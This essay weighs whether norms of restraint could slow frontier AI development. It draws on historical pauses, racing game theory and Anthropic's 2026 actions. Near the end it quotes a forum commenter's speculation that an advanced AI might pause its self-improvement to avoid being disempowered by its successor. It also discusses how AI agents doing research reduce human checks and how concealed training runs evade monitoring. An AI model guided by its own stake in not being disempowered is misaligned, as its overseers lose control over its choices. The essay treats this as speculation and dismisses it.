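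Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model in capability research was probably the clearest line anyone in AI drew in 2026. Outsiders can count the days, but the rule's scope is less clear because Anthropic still decides which models advance the frontier and which projects count as capability research.

### Few groups, and little to see

Having few participants makes agreement easier but does not ensure it. In 1939 only the Paris and Columbia teams needed to agree, and the plan still failed because the French believed that many others were close behind. In 1974 several groups could do the experiments and more were about to join, yet the pause held. It lasted only seven months, and no one knows whether it would have held for years.

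AI starts with an advantage here because it has few leading developers. In early 2025 Amodei told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies and one Chinese company could make models at or near the frontier. Grace guessed in 2022 that convincing the ten most important laboratory leaders of the danger would produce "a decent slow-down", though she admitted to having little evidence. The events of 2026 partly tested her guess. Leaders of several companies publicly supported pacing, but the delays to model development that year lasted only weeks. Convincing leaders is evidently not enough when each of them still expects the others to continue.

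Open-weight models also weaken the advantage. A laboratory that could never have trained a frontier model can download one that is a few months behind and build on it. If the leading companies paused, more groups would get close enough to overtake them.

Whether others can see a breach depends on which part of AI development they are watching. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* compares historical attempts to ban technologies and finds that bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, and tend to fail when people can develop it cheaply in places that are hard to monitor. In the 1990s the American government tried to restrict the export of strong encryption, but computer code was too easy to copy and carry across borders.

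Frontier AI training needs enormous data centres, but an improved training method is only an idea and some code. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, quotes the company's warning that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that the incentive to defect quietly is enormous. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* also counts the computing infrastructure as an obstacle to monitoring. Activity inside a data centre is hard to monitor, but a government can at least find and inspect the building, which no one could do with encryption software.

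Secrecy also affects how a norm ends. According to AI Impacts, climate scientists treated geoengineering as taboo until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo. The number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold within two years. That was a cascade like the one in Granovetter's model, and it happened because everyone could read the journal. A secret breach at an AI company would not set off a cascade straight away. But companies that know breaches can stay secret may assume one has already happened and act accordingly.

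### Who controls what a researcher needs

Disapproval has the most effect when it comes from people who can withhold something researchers need. The NIH could stop a grant, and He Jiankui lost his university post. The flu researchers, by contrast, had the support of the agency that funded them, and the embryo-editing start-ups found investors who did not share the scientists' objections. This condition fits the cases better than most of the other conditions do, although the physicists of 1940 are a partial exception. Journal editors could keep the physicists' papers out of print, but the war had already persuaded most of the physicists to cooperate.

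Computing power is the scarcest input to frontier AI, and Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, considers it the best source of leverage. He works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. The most advanced AI chips depend on a few firms, including TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which supplies equipment that chipmakers need. A government that controlled those supplies could slow every laboratory that relied on them. These firms have little reason to restrict supply voluntarily, since they earn money from the AI race.

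Governments have shown they can act quickly. Goldstein reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. But Goldstein also mentions reports that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations. A government that wants the most capable models for its own use can't be relied on to uphold a norm against building them.

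Senior researchers are another scarce input. Companies compete for them, and a few dozen who refused to automate AI research could seriously delay a project. Many of the 1,386 people who signed the July statement had this power, but none of them pledged to use it. Many also own shares in their employers, and AI companies offer unusually large individual rewards. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) concludes that governance below the level of the state reduces some risks but is not sufficient where individual rewards work against it.

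More encouragingly, Sandberg thinks bans affect research and commercial development more than they affect the technology itself, because researchers usually work openly in organisations that want to obey the law and keep their funding. Drug prohibition did little to stop drug use, but it drastically reduced scientific research on the drugs. Frontier AI companies are the law-abiding kind of organisation, and having offices, customers and shareholders would make it difficult for them to carry on in secret after a ban.

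### What a defector gains

Biologists waited in 1974, when none of them was close to a product, but by 1977 they were racing to clone the insulin gene. Sandberg attributes the success of bans on human cloning simply to low demand. Geoengineering is an imperfect counterexample. AI Impacts estimates that it could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and would cost about a thousandth of that, yet the countries that would benefit most have not pursued it. AI Impacts says the example's main weakness is that the benefit would be spread across the world, so no one could collect much of it. By contrast, a company that builds a better AI model can sell it the same week.

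A company or country that holds back also risks letting a less careful rival take the lead. Many people in AI consider this the decisive objection to restraint. Amodei wrote in September that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". The argument has some force even for people who think the technology is very dangerous, because they would rather have careful developers control it.

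*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes and then rejects the version of this argument that applies to states. Here AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system at least as capable as the best people at every kind of intellectual work. The case for racing assumes that AGI is possible soon, that rivals are racing or will race, and that whoever controls AGI first gains a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. It also assumes that a country's security depends on who gains that advantage. On these assumptions, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced.

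Grace argues that the danger of the technology changes the game. In her simplest model, each of two players can build or hold back. Building uses up one unit, and a player who builds alone takes all ten of the other's units. But if either builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which both lose everything. The table gives one player's average payoff.

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
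| Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| Build | −1 | −6 |

At these odds each player does best by matching the rival, but this depends on the probability of disaster, *p*. Building alone yields 9 − 20*p* on average, which beats holding back only if *p* is below 45%. Against a rival who builds, building is better until *p* reaches 90%. So below 45% both players build, above 90% neither does, and in between they can settle on both building or both holding back, as in Bicchieri's account of norms.

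Grace reports that the typical machine-learning researcher puts the chance of AI causing human extinction at 5% to 10%. Players in this game who believed that would race. But her payoffs make extinction no worse than losing all one's possessions to a rival. If extinction means losing 100 units instead of ten, building alone stops being worthwhile at a risk of about 8%. So people who agree about the odds can still disagree about racing if they disagree about how much worse extinction would be than defeat.

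Carlsmith makes the same point with different numbers. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50% if one country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. Each country then has good reason to rush if the other rushes and to go slowly if the other does. But he adds that a government or company that does not believe in the danger will rush whatever the others do.

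Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 each if neither side races, 2 each if both do, and 0 for being left behind. They lower the 2 to 1 because a hurried race makes catastrophe more likely, and the 4 to 3 because the winner might not be able to dominate anyone. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with their numbers, racing still scores the same as holding back if the rival holds back, and higher if the rival races. Their case therefore depends on a further argument that a country that races makes its rivals more likely to race too.

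They support this with evidence that no full race was under way in 2025. Governments were investing relatively little in frontier models, researchers still moved between countries, and companies were giving away model weights that a country at war would have guarded. They cite research that found no sign that China was racing to AGI. They also doubt that anyone could keep a decisive lead, because AI companies cannot yet prevent a determined state from stealing their models.

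These are good arguments against a government crash programme, but they are less effective against the pressure on companies, which race for customers whether or not any state is trying to dominate the world. Some of the evidence is also dated. Goldstein describes China as determined to erase America's advantage in computing power. In a passage StanislavKrym quotes from Amodei's November essay, Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. An American delay of a few weeks would barely affect that lead, but a year's delay could eliminate it.

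### Promises that rivals can believe

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, write about states rather than laboratories. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. They expressly leave aside the option of not building such AI. They want to prevent a frightened rival from attacking first, but a rival that felt less threatened would also have less reason to race to build such AI.

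Patell and Guest find such promises hard to make credible. A penalty for breaking a promise that looks large today may seem trivial to a country that has since become vastly more powerful. Leaders and their intentions also change, so a sincere promise may not bind whoever is in charge later. They are more hopeful when rivals are uncertain about what AI can do and what America intends, because a modest reassurance may then be enough to prevent an attack.

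Both problems also apply to companies. In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its safety measures didn't keep up, when the promise demanded little of it. It withdrew the unconditional version in 2026, when keeping it might have meant falling permanently behind competitors. Outsiders also look for a commercial motive. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares only days before it called for the option to slow down. A promise is easier to believe if breaking it would be expensive or physically difficult, so permanently moving staff or letting in outside evaluators adds more credibility than publishing an essay.

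### Safer ways to get the same thing

Safer substitutes can make restraint easier. Contained experiments made the limits on recombinant DNA easier to accept, and embryo testing leaves few couples in need of gene editing. Sandberg gives an older example from outside science: petroleum products made whale oil unnecessary. But a substitute only helps if the person tempted to cross the line wants what it provides. Sperm washing already protected the children in He Jiankui's trial from their fathers' HIV, but it could not bring him the scientific recognition he wanted. In the H5N1 dispute, scientists disagreed about whether a safer substitute existed.

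AI has partial substitutes. Grace thinks narrow systems built for medicine could deliver many of the benefits people hope for from more general ones. Carlsmith discusses a similar proposal to build powerful tools without combining generality, autonomy and high capability in one system, but he expects this to sacrifice more than its supporters hope. Market demand supports his view, since customers pay a great deal for agents that can handle any task without supervision, which is the combination the proposal would give up.

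Individual researchers have a better substitute in safety research. Someone who is good at training models can usually also work on making them safe, often for the same employer and at similar pay. In November, Anthropic moved staff from the teams that build its models to safety work. Such moves are less effective at slowing the whole field, because safety research can also produce better products.

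### Rules that arrive before the breach

The rules on recombinant DNA and blinding laser weapons came before anyone had built a business or a military plan around the forbidden activity. The NIH issued its guidelines on recombinant DNA before any known violation and before the first biotechnology products. An international protocol banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them in battle. Sandberg quotes the Red Cross as saying that no weapon of military interest had been banned before its use in battle since exploding bullets in 1868.

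Early rules are not essential, however. No law required American physicists to withhold their papers in 1940. After the first gene-edited babies were born, punishment and new Chinese laws seem to have strengthened the norm against creating them. An unpunished breach can destroy a norm, but punishing a breach can show everyone that the norm has force. The H5N1 case is closer to an unpunished breach, because the researchers who crossed the line published their results and kept their careers.

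Sandberg refers to the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology is easiest to steer before people understand its effects and hard to change by the time they do. AI is well past the easy stage. AI Impacts points out that the taboo on geoengineering worked by keeping a young field small, whereas AI already has a huge literature and many people who have built careers on it. AI also has no agreed rule that someone would have to be the first to break. Companies already use AI to speed up AI research, so a rule against doing so would require them to give up an existing practice.

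Norms and regulation can still reinforce each other late in a technology's life. Nuclear power was already an established industry when public opposition and stricter rules began to slow it around 1970. AI Impacts thinks the strongest norm there is the one against defying the safety regulator. Executives who would argue for weaker rules would never suggest building a reactor without a licence. It also notes that regulators get blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something useful, which makes them cautious. An AI regulator could become similarly cautious, for better or worse.

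### When AI agents do the research

All of these conditions assume that people do the research. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company added in May. In one experiment on an open safety problem, two researchers achieved 23% of the possible improvement in about a week, while a team of AI agents achieved 97% using about $18,000 of computing. People still chose the problem and decided how to score the results, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

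Automation threatens unwritten norms because they work through people. A researcher can refuse a task, warn a colleague or resign, and fears losing the respect of others in the field, whereas an AI agent has no career to lose. As agents take over the work, a company also needs fewer people to agree with what it is doing. Suppose each person who knows about a secret project has an independent 5% chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one person does so is 92% if fifty people know and 23% if five do.

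One employee quoted in Anthropic's essay describes a change related to norms, though the essay does not discuss norms itself. Colleagues used to rely on each other for small favours, each of which created "a little debt, a little mutual awareness". Claude is faster and requires no favour in return, so people ask each other for help less often. The employee regretted the lost collaboration. Asking colleagues for help is also how people find out what others are working on and whether anyone objects.

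For now, automation also makes the remaining people more important. Anthropic says humans are still better at choosing which problems matter and which results to trust. If a few senior researchers direct thousands of agents, a norm among those few could control a great deal of work. But they would also have the most money and prestige at stake, and fewer colleagues to disagree with them.

The agents themselves might be able to observe a norm. One option Patell and Guest list is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how an AI model should behave. A company could similarly train its agents to refuse certain kinds of self-improvement research, or to report it to an outside body. If the training worked, this would be more reliable than hoping each employee objects. But the company could also retrain the agents, so the rule would last only as long as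 the company wanted it to. And because many agents are copies of the same model, a flaw in one would probably be a flaw in all of them.

Some people expect capable AI to be cautious for its own reasons. In a discussion of *On the Adolescence of Technology*, one commenter speculated that an advanced AI would halt full self-improvement until it knew how to align its successor, because an unaligned successor might disempower it. Another commenter called this "unreasonably hopeful". Nobody has good evidence either way, and a safety plan should not depend on such caution.

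AI could also help people enforce a norm. Carlsmith thinks AI labour might improve the technology for monitoring chips and verifying agreements. He warns that the AI doing this work would have to be safe. He also warns that AI labour may help less with slowing down than with safety research, because slowing down is more of a political problem than a technical one.

### Stopping a line of work and delaying it

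Most of the restraint that held only delayed the work. The fission papers came out in 1946, and the DNA experiments resumed after seven months. Even the opponents of mirror bacteria and embryo editing mostly ask people to wait for evidence of safety or for a fixed number of years. Stopping a technology for good is much harder, because every capable group has to hold back indefinitely and new groups keep appearing. Sandberg writes that, historically, "none of the bans have been watertight."

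For many technologies, partial restraint is good enough. Nuclear waste grows roughly in proportion to the number of plants, so a norm that prevents half the plants prevents about half the waste. AI Impacts points out that AI may be different, because a single very powerful system could endanger everyone. If so, a norm as strong as the one that constrains nuclear power could delay the disaster but would not prevent it.

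How long a delay could last depends partly on how fast algorithms improve. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a group with a tenth of the leaders' computing power would catch up with the paused leaders in a little over two years, and a group with a hundredth would need about four and a half. Algorithms might improve more slowly during a pause, because fewer people would be working on them with less computing power, or faster if AI did more of the research. Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition of countries could probably enforce a pause of a few years, but doubts that one could last for decades. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly think that deterrence, in which states threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous projects, could slow progress for a while but not halt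 it permanently.

Delaying AI by even a few years could help a great deal. Grace argues that political relations and public opinion can change quickly, so people might be able to agree on more after a single year. Carlsmith estimates that delay is worthwhile as long as each extra year lowers the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage points. He weighs that gain against the people who die each year waiting for AI's medical benefits, and against other threats to civilisation that AI might reduce. He thinks the first few years of a pause would easily meet this standard, though several decades might not.

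That calculation assumes that researchers use the time well and that someone can decide when to resume. Within one country, a regulator could examine a company's evidence of safety without revealing its secrets. Carlsmith thinks this would be much harder between rival countries, because inspectors would need to see the methods behind a new model and could pass them to their own governments. A leading country might therefore refuse to join, or insist on a simple halt with no agreed way to end it. One of Carlsmith's main worries about international restraint is that enforcement could also concentrate power in whoever runs it.

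Delay can also change the order in which technologies arrive. Sandberg takes seriously the conjecture that people will eventually develop every important technology that is possible, and concludes that they should speed up protective technologies and slow down the dangerous ones they protect against. A norm among AI companies could do this without stopping any research permanently, but it would have to delay self-improvement research for longer than safety research. During its training delay, Anthropic moved staff towards alignment and security while its other research continued, so the delay met this condition only partly.
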